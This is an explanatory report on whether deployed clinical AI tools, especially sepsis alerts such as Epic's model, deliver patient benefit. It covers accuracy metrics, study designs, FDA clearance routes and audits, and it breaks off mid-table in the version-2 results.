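# How well do deployed clinical AI systems deliver the benefits claimed for them?

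## What do clinical AI systems do, and what would count as a benefit?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from medical images, records or text and helps staff detect disease, predict which patients will get worse, write notes or choose treatments. Hospitals have used simple predictive scores for decades. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases which features are associated with which outcomes. In the last few years, they have also used large language models, which generate text. Developers claim that these systems catch disease earlier, save lives and free up clinicians' time. Measuring accuracy is not enough to test these claims, because an accurate output may not change a patient's care.

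### The main kinds of system

Image-reading systems analyse scans, X-rays and photographs. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a triage tool that flags a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) on a chest scan and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the scan, and the software changes only how soon that happens.

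Risk scores combine vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record into a single number, and alert staff when it passes a set level. The same guide describes a nurse whose pager goes off at 2 a.m. because a score has flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient has no fever and looks well, and the algorithm has produced three sepsis alerts in one shift.

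Stand-alone screening tools give a result without a specialist reading the test first, so a clinic can offer a check that it otherwise could not. General practices in Australia tried one for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. According to the review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, the system's report went straight into the consultation with the family doctor, but the clinics could not capture an image for a substantial proportion of the people recruited.

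Language models do two different jobs. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. Other products answer clinicians' questions about evidence and treatment. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that one of these, OpenEvidence, has become a dominant product at the point of care.

### How widely hospitals and doctors use them

The best current figures come from a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used it to estimate that 81% of hospitals had some form of AI. The share with generative AI, which produces text, rose from 32% to 77% in about a year. By use, 73% of hospitals had AI that drafts notes from recorded consultations, 70% had AI that predicts risks for inpatients, 55% had AI that helps interpret images and 41%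 had AI that recommends treatments. One person answered for each hospital, so a "yes" could mean that a single ward used AI or that the whole hospital did.

Physicians themselves report more modest use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research, at 39%, while 28% used AI to document visits and billing and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The two surveys cover different populations, since many physicians work outside hospitals, but the gap between 73% of hospitals and 28% of physicians suggests that many physicians don't use the tools their hospitals have bought. Some AI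 products count as medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 of these by December 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### The chain from accuracy to benefit

Adoption is not benefit. For a system to help patients, five things have to hold:

1. The output is accurate.
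2. Someone who can act on it sees it in time.
3. That person does something they would not have done anyway.
4. The action helps the patient.
5. The help exceeds the harm and the cost, counted over everyone the system touches.

A sepsis alert may be accurate and the nurse may read it at once, but it changes nothing if the doctor has already started antibiotics. If the alert leads the doctor to start them an hour earlier, that hour has to matter to the patient's survival. The gain also has to outweigh the unnecessary antibiotics given to other patients, the interruptions to staff, and the price of the software. A model that forecasts a patient's course can influence outcomes only when it changes how staff manage the patient, as *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* points out, and it can do harm if a low score leads a doctor to withhold a treatment that would have worked.

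The same chain applies to an AI scribe, but the intended end point is saving the clinician time and energy. Correcting the scribe's draft therefore has to take less effort than writing the note, and any errors the clinician misses count against the benefit.

Vendors' claims usually concern accuracy, which comes before any effect on care. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published evidence on 173 radiology products on sale in Europe. They sorted papers into six levels by what each paper measured: technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, and effects on the radiologist's judgement, on treatment, on patient outcomes and on society's costs. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed paper. Of the 421 papers added since an earlier count in 2020, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy and about 24% reached any of the four higher levels,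 about the same share as in the earlier count. Their search stopped in March 2023, before the large breast-screening trials appeared, so the evidence on breast screening is now better.

The documents that manufacturers send to the regulator have the same gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices and found that 166 reported sensitivity and three reported patient outcomes. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging AI, and none had measured patients' health afterwards, even though one had more than 30,000 participants. For language models, even the evidence of accuracy may not come from real patients. Handler cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only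 5% used real patient data.

### How to read an accuracy claim

Most of these systems produce a score and warn staff when it reaches a set level, called the alert threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

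Both measures start from knowledge that nobody has at the bedside, namely whether the patient is ill. The nurse with the pager needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have, or go on to have, the condition. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people the system checks:

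PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% checks 10,000 patients, of whom 3% have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| No alert | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 180 divided by 1,150, or about 16%. Roughly five alerts in six are false, and the system still misses 120 of the 300 ill patients. False alerts outnumber true ones because 10% of the 9,700 patients who aren't ill is far more than 60% of the 300 who are. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this system classifies 89% of patients correctly, while a system that never raised an alert would be right about 97% of them.

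Better software reduces the problem but does not remove it. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the example of a product, on sale in Europe and cleared in the United States, that detects unsuspected pulmonary embolisms. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%. At a prevalence of 3%, 63% of its flags would be false. They add that in the studies manufacturers submit for regulatory approval, often about half the patients have the disease, mainly because this keeps the sample to a manageable size. In a test set like that, the system in the table, unchanged, would have a PPV of 86% instead of 16%.

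Papers and brochures often lead with another figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It covers all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models, but it reflects only how the model ranks patients. It does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the condition.

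A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still misjudge how large their risks are. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women whose data were not used to build it, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but women who almost certainly had cancer would then get advice against the surgery they needed. Klontzas and colleagues think AUROC can mislead when a condition is rare, and Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for saying so, but neither group thinks that a high AUROC shows a tool to be useful.

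Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to find one true case. For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from several countries put reasonable thresholds between 5% and 40%. The system in the table produces 5.4 false alerts for each true one, so it is worth having only if a true alert does at least 5.4 times as much good as a false alert does harm.

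How much a correct alert helps depends on whether doctors were already treating the patient, whether staff act on the alert, and whether earlier treatment changes the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors were already treating 90 of the 180 correctly flagged patients, that staff act on 60 of the other 90 alerts, and that earlier treatment changes the outcome for one in ten of those 60. Six patients in 10,000 then benefit, and staff have handled 1,150 alerts. That may well be worth the work if the condition is deadly, but the system's accuracy figures would be the same even if no patients had benefited.

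### What each kind of study can show

The cheapest kind of study is a retrospective test, which runs the model on old records and compares its output with what happened to the patients. This can establish how accurate the model is for those patients, but not whether it changes care, because nobody saw the output at the time. If the records come from the same hospitals and years as the data used to build the model, good results may not carry over to other hospitals or years.

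External validation addresses that last weakness by testing a finished model on patients from places or times that its builders did not use. The ADNEX test, for example, used women recruited between 2015 and 2019 to test a model built on data from women recruited between 1999 and 2012. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping (differences known as distribution shift), so external validation is much harder to pass than a retrospective test on familiar data, but it still measures accuracy.

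A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after a hospital switches a system on, so it includes patients whose care the output could have altered. But other changes over the same period can also affect outcomes. The death rate may fall because of a new treatment protocol or a mild winter, or because a new alert leads staff to record milder cases, which makes the average case look more survivable. *When impact trials are not feasible* includes the design among several fallbacks for researchers who cannot run a trial.

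In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or sites to use the system or go without it. On average, the groups then differ only in whether they use the system, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the system as those staff used it. Randomising individual patients can distort the comparison, because a doctor may learn from the system and apply the lesson to patients in the comparison group. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* therefore recommends randomising whole centres, which is expensive and requires many sites. Researchers have formally studied the effect on health of only a very small proportion of prediction models, according to *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*.

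In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool, and sites adopt it at intervals in random order until all have it. Investigators can compare sites with one another in the same month and each site with its own past. Hospitals tend to accept this design more readily because all of them eventually get the tool. The protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a Brazilian trial of chest X-ray software that uses the design with whole cities as its units. The design's weakness is that more sites have the tool in the later months, so analysts have to separate its effect from other changes over the same period, and the result depends partly on how they model the trend.

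Even a well-run trial provides evidence only about the outcome it measures. The primary-care review that covers the glaucoma tool also covers two randomised trials of software for finding undiagnosed disease. In one, AI analysis of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% of patients to 2.1%. In the other, a dementia marker that software computed from health records led to no more diagnoses than usual care (10.3% against 12.4%), although pairing the marker with a patient-reported questionnaire raised the figure to 15.4%. New diagnoses are a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers use in place of a patient-centred outcome such as death, disability or quality of life. The electrocardiogram result shows that doctors diagnosed more patients with weak hearts, but it doesn't show whether those patients lived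 longer or felt better.

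## What must be shown before a tool is sold?

A company can sell clinical AI in the United States without showing that it makes any patient better off. Most products only have to perform about as well as something already on the market, and some software needs no permission.

### The three routes

Premarket approval is the FDA's strictest route. It applies mainly to devices that could cause serious injury, and the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no counterpart on the market. The 510(k) route is for a device that resembles one already on legal sale, known as its predicate. Almost all clinical AI comes through 510(k). Of the 691 devices in the audit of public summaries mentioned earlier, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

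A 510(k) applicant has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Where their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and testing must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Nobody has to show that the predicate improved care, so if the first product in a line reached the market on retrospective accuracy alone, its successors can do the same by matching it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass down the chain of predicates in this way.

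In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis (FDA, 2024). It was the first AI sepsis tool the agency had authorised, according to MedTech Dive. The order created a new device type and set conditions for every later product of that type. The manufacturer must test the software on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, check that staff can interpret the output, and monitor performance after sale. These conditions concern accuracy and safe use, and none requires evidence that fewer patients die or that they recover sooner.

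Two years later FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device as substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore, although the two products have rather different uses. The ImmunoScore gives one score for a patient when a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian device continuously monitors adults in the emergency department and on the wards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

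Bayesian Health tested its device on 7,732 hospital stays, 233 of which involved sepsis. The company had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met that target at 89.5% (interval 88.8% to 90.2%), but sensitivity missed it at 79.4% (74.2% to 84.6%). The FDA still accepted that the device was equivalent to an earlier device, based on "the totality of device performance". That included a positive predictive value of 11.7% for individual flags, or between seven and eight false or badly timed flags for each useful one.

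A reasonable defence of this decision is that the sensitivity result fell just short, and that a low PPV is hard to avoid when only 3% of patients have the condition. But the public summary gives no accuracy figures for the ImmunoScore, so an outside reader cannot check the equivalence. Medical Device Network credited the clearance to a prospective study in which patients were less likely to die when doctors responded promptly to the alerts, but the public summary contains no data on deaths.

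### Updating a cleared model

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared model normally has to apply for a new clearance. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA database lists no such plan for the Bayesian device.

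The FDA has repeatedly cleared Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical to mark suspicious areas on mammograms. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA summaries, the first version entered the US market in 2018 on the basis of a study in which radiologists read stored mammograms. ScreenPoint then compared version 1.7.0 with version 1.6.0, and in 2022 the FDA cleared version 1.7.2 after a comparison on 10,690 stored exams with its predicate, the previously cleared device used as a reference. The predicate for version 2.1.0 was version 1.7.2. According to the FDA summary, the newer version detected cancer more accurately in a test on 10,207 exams, 1,350 of them with confirmed cancer.

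Each comparison gives some reason to think that Transpara was getting better at finding cancer in stored images, but none measured what happened to women whose radiologists used it. Even when a version has been tested in a good trial, hospitals may soon be using a different one because the software is repeatedly updated.

### Software that needs no clearance

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's remit. The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions:

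1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

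A program that warns of a dangerous drug interaction can avoid being classed as a device, but the FDA gives a sepsis alert as an example of a device because it delivers a specific diagnostic output and staff dealing with an emergency are unlikely to have time to check the reasoning behind it. The agency connects this lack of time to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, which gets worse under time pressure. It also classes as a device any software that uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating.

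Yet a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, reached more than half of US hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It did so without FDA clearance. The model was easy to adopt partly because it worked inside the record system Epic's customers already had. Researchers who tested the model attributed its spread to both this ease of integration and loose federal rules, according to *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

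The rules were also unclear. Some predictive tools sat in a "gray area" until the FDA issued its final guidance in September 2022, as Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* reports. The FDA said in that guidance that such tools were devices, but hospitals were already using them routinely. Before the ImmunoScore was authorised, no hospital had publicly reported turning off a sepsis tool to comply, and the FDA had announced no action against a hospital for using one. Such guidance is not binding. It sets out how the FDA interprets the law, and the agency decides when to enforce that law.

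The current guidance is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote and holding back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One complaint was that a tool had to offer several options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

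In the agency's examples, this leniency can extend to software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but not to the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. None of the examples involves an ambient scribe or a chatbot that answers open-ended clinical questions, so developers of those products have to work out from the four conditions whether their products qualify.

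*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes in January 2026 without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A day later the agency withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports.

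### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a CE mark for AI that counts as a medical device, as *Transforming sepsis management* describes. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body, rather than a central agency, checks the manufacturer's file, which must include a clinical evaluation. That evaluation can rest on accuracy studies and published literature, so a CE mark does not imply a trial either. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, which take effect in stages. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices as well as those with its own mark, and since June 2025 it has required manufacturers to monitor devices more closely after sale.

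### What the audits found

An audit covered 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The public summaries for 323 of them did not describe a study design. Six summaries reported data from a randomised trial. These figures reflect only what the summaries disclosed, and manufacturers may have run studies that they left out.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked beyond the summaries, searching for trials and publications on 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They removed duplicates, which may be why their total is lower than the 1,430 given earlier. Thirty-four devices had a registered trial, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication from one. Only three had a trial whose primary endpoint was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind.

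The figure of three is probably an undercount. The team took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, which manufacturers write before clearance, so any trial registered later will be missing. To find publications, the team ran an automated search that paired product and company names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". That search will miss papers that don't name the product in the expected way. The team also classified trials by primary endpoint alone, so a trial that counted deaths as a secondary measure would not qualify.

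The audit almost certainly omits an important trial, MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, even though the paper's introduction cites an early report of it. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared that version on 2 June 2021, more than four years before the audit's cut-off. Yet none of the audit's 34 trials is listed as taking place solely in one country outside the United States, although one has no recorded location.

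Adding MASAI would raise the number of devices with a trial but might not raise the number with patient-centred evidence. The number of cancers found at screening is a surrogate endpoint, and it is a matter of judgement whether cancers that appear between screening rounds count as serious illness under the audit's definition.

The broader finding holds despite these problems. Even if the audit missed nine such devices for every one it found, the true total would be 30 out of 1,357, or about 2%. The audit can't show that AI is worse than other medical technology in this respect, because it has no comparison group of devices without AI.

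### Recalls and adverse events

Evidence of harm after sale is also thin. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, November 2024) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events, counting each device in each recall separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43%) came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate that earlier research reported for 510(k) devices in general.

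Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the clearance year and the specialty. This is consistent with testing catching faults before sale, but doesn't prove it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they may differ from private companies in what they sell and how widely they sell it. Some recalls also have little to do with AI. The audit of 691 devices found recalls of scanners with faulty locking mechanisms and of scanners whose lubricating grease left marks on images of the head.

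That audit found 489 adverse-event reports involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The small number of injuries does not prove the devices are safe, because some harms may go unreported. A scanner that stops working gets noticed the same day, but if software fails to mark a cancer and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not find out for a year or more, and by then nobody may think to report the software.

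### Light entry or staged evidence

Many tools leave the decision with a clinician who would have made it anyway, which limits the harm they can do. Requiring every program that reorders a radiologist's worklist to undergo a trial with deaths as the endpoint would keep useful products off the market for years, and that delay would harm patients too. Software also changes faster than researchers can complete trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who favour stricter rules, accept that a product may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The FDA cleared versions 1.7.0 and 1.7.2 of Transpara only 14 months apart.

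Another argument for requiring less evidence before sale is that much of a tool's effect can't be known until hospitals adopt it, because it depends on the staff who use the tool and the patients they treat. Transpara's history partly supports this argument. The tool entered the US market on the basis of retrospective tests, and a large randomised trial of a later version followed.

The argument depends on somebody collecting the evidence after a tool is sold, and the audits suggest this seldom happens. Companies have little reason to pay for it. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward clearance and insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit. A company already selling its product also has more to lose from a disappointing trial than to gain from a good one. Of the 34 registered trials, industry sponsored 32, and 28 had accuracy or another surrogate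 as their primary endpoint.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies provide evidence in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its software on diverse past records and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in normal clinical work, with safety and usability endpoints. After clearance, it would have to run a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with patient-centred endpoints.

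The sample sizes look too low for some of the most important tools. The paper justifies the figure of 500 partly by noting that most existing trials fall short of it, which is not a statistical reason. The figure of 2,000 would be too low to reliably test a sepsis alert that cut deaths among patients with sepsis from 15% to 12%, which would be an excellent result. A conventional trial would need about 4,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. Detecting differences between subgroups would take even more patients. A fixed minimum of 2,000 could therefore lead to repeated inconclusive trials, which companies might present as showing no problem.

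A post-clearance requirement also needs a penalty for ignoring it. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. This would keep market entry quick while giving the company a reason to finish the trial. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support*, would put more of the regulation at the level of the organisation that uses the algorithm.

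Sepsis alerts seem good candidates for expiring clearances. They affect urgent treatment, many hospitals want them, and a stepped-wedge trial could run while those hospitals adopt them. But expiring clearances would not affect vendors that never sought clearance, so the FDA would also have to enforce its existing rules against the uncleared alerts that hospitals already use.

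## What happened with the Epic sepsis model?

Most of the independent tests of Epic's sepsis model came after hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. Those tests showed that the first version was much less accurate than Epic had reported, and that some of its apparent early warning came from orders doctors had already placed. The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is considerably better at ranking patients by risk, but most of its alerts are still false.

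### Why hospitals wanted an early warning

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which seem to work better when doctors start them early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is hard to recognise, because early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes and there is no definitive test. Software that continuously checks every patient's record could in principle catch cases that busy staff overlook.

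Epic fitted the first version to data from three health systems, using a method called penalised logistic regression. The method multiplies each item of information about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item from the record, such as age, an existing illness, a vital sign, a laboratory result, a medicine or a procedure. Each b is a weight, and every hospital got the same weights. Epic set them so that the calculated risks matched, as closely as possible, which past patients had sepsis. The "penalty" counts against large weights during fitting, so a weight stays small unless the data strongly support a larger one. This makes the model less likely to pick up patterns peculiar to the original hospitals. The software typically recalculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted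 staff when it reached a threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

### What Epic reported and what others measured

Epic told its customers that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). An early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), found a fairly close AUROC of 0.73 across 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One of its authors worked at Epic. The hospitals' existing warning score had an AUROC of 0.62.

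In that study, the model's score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model wasn't running in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay. Even so, staff had probably begun to investigate many of these patients before the score reached the threshold.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a much less favourable result, an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold of 6 that Michigan had chosen, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, about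 one for every 38 patients with an alert. An alert had the clearest chance of changing treatment for these 183 patients.

Epic disputed the study and criticised the researchers for taking a "hypothetical approach" (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company told MedCity News (2021) that the study had left out the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also said administrators could see the full formula, and it pointed to the Colorado results.

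Poor tuning doesn't explain the low AUROC, because a hospital can tune an alert by moving its threshold, and the AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. Michigan's threshold was also within the range Epic suggested. Refitting the weights to local patients might have helped, but version 1 came with fixed weights.

Epic had a better case on the definition of sepsis. The Colorado researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it had a billing code for sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria from two federal agencies. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was right on its own definition but thought that definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Dutta and colleagues mention another study based on diagnosis codes,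 which got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. So the model came closer to Epic's claims when researchers identified sepsis by hospital codes than by clinical criteria.

Later studies showed how much the model's performance depended on the hospital. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023) covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked US hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did.

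The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan. The AUROC doesn't automatically fall when a condition becomes more common, so patients with sepsis were probably harder to distinguish from those without it at these hospitals. For example, someone having chemotherapy may have abnormal blood counts whether or not they have sepsis.

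The model also performed poorly in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits during 2023. For predicting sepsis within six hours of an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

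### How a model can detect a doctor's suspicion

The late alerts have a plausible explanation in the model's inputs, which included antibiotics. Consider how a typical "success" might come about:

1. A doctor examines a feverish, confused patient, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics.
2. The orders enter the electronic record.
3. The software next calculates the score up to 15 minutes later. The antibiotics push it over the threshold, and an alert goes out.
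4. Some hours later, the patient's organs have deteriorated enough to meet the formal criteria for sepsis.
5. A researcher looking back at the records sees an alert before the onset of sepsis and counts it as a correct early warning.

The doctor learned nothing from this alert. Researchers call this problem label leakage because the data the model uses to predict the answer already contains information about it.

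Epic's choice of training label made this more likely. According to the University of Michigan, Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, and set the time of onset at the moment clinicians intervened. Hospitals assign billing codes based on what doctors diagnosed and treated. Patients whose doctors suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics would therefore have been much more likely to receive the code, which makes antibiotics a very good predictor of the label. Training favors good predictors, whether they are early signs of illness or reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Tech Brew (2021) quotes Singh as saying, "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing."

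Billing codes probably also mislabelled patients whose doctors never recognised their sepsis. These patients would usually have no sepsis code, so Epic's training data would count them as free of sepsis. Training on such cases lowers the scores of similar patients, for whom an alert would be most valuable.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much the model depended on clinicians' actions. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

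| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is not evidence of early warning, because it includes scores from patients who already met the criteria. The 0.62 is close to the 2021 result. When the researchers removed scores from after clinicians had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. This restriction affected most cases, since clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the stays with sepsis.

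Leakage may not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when less information is available. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's decline came from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on orders. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

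### Version 2

Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Version 2 replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

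The new label follows Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. To identify cases in patient records, researchers usually look for a culture and antibiotics, as signs that doctors suspected an infection, plus a worsening in organ function. This label reflects the illness more closely than a billing code does, but it still depends on what doctors do. A patient whom nobody cultured or treated can't count as a case, so neither training nor testing can show whether the model would have caught sepsis that everyone missed.

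The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covers 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned version 2 of the model to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers used the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
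|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
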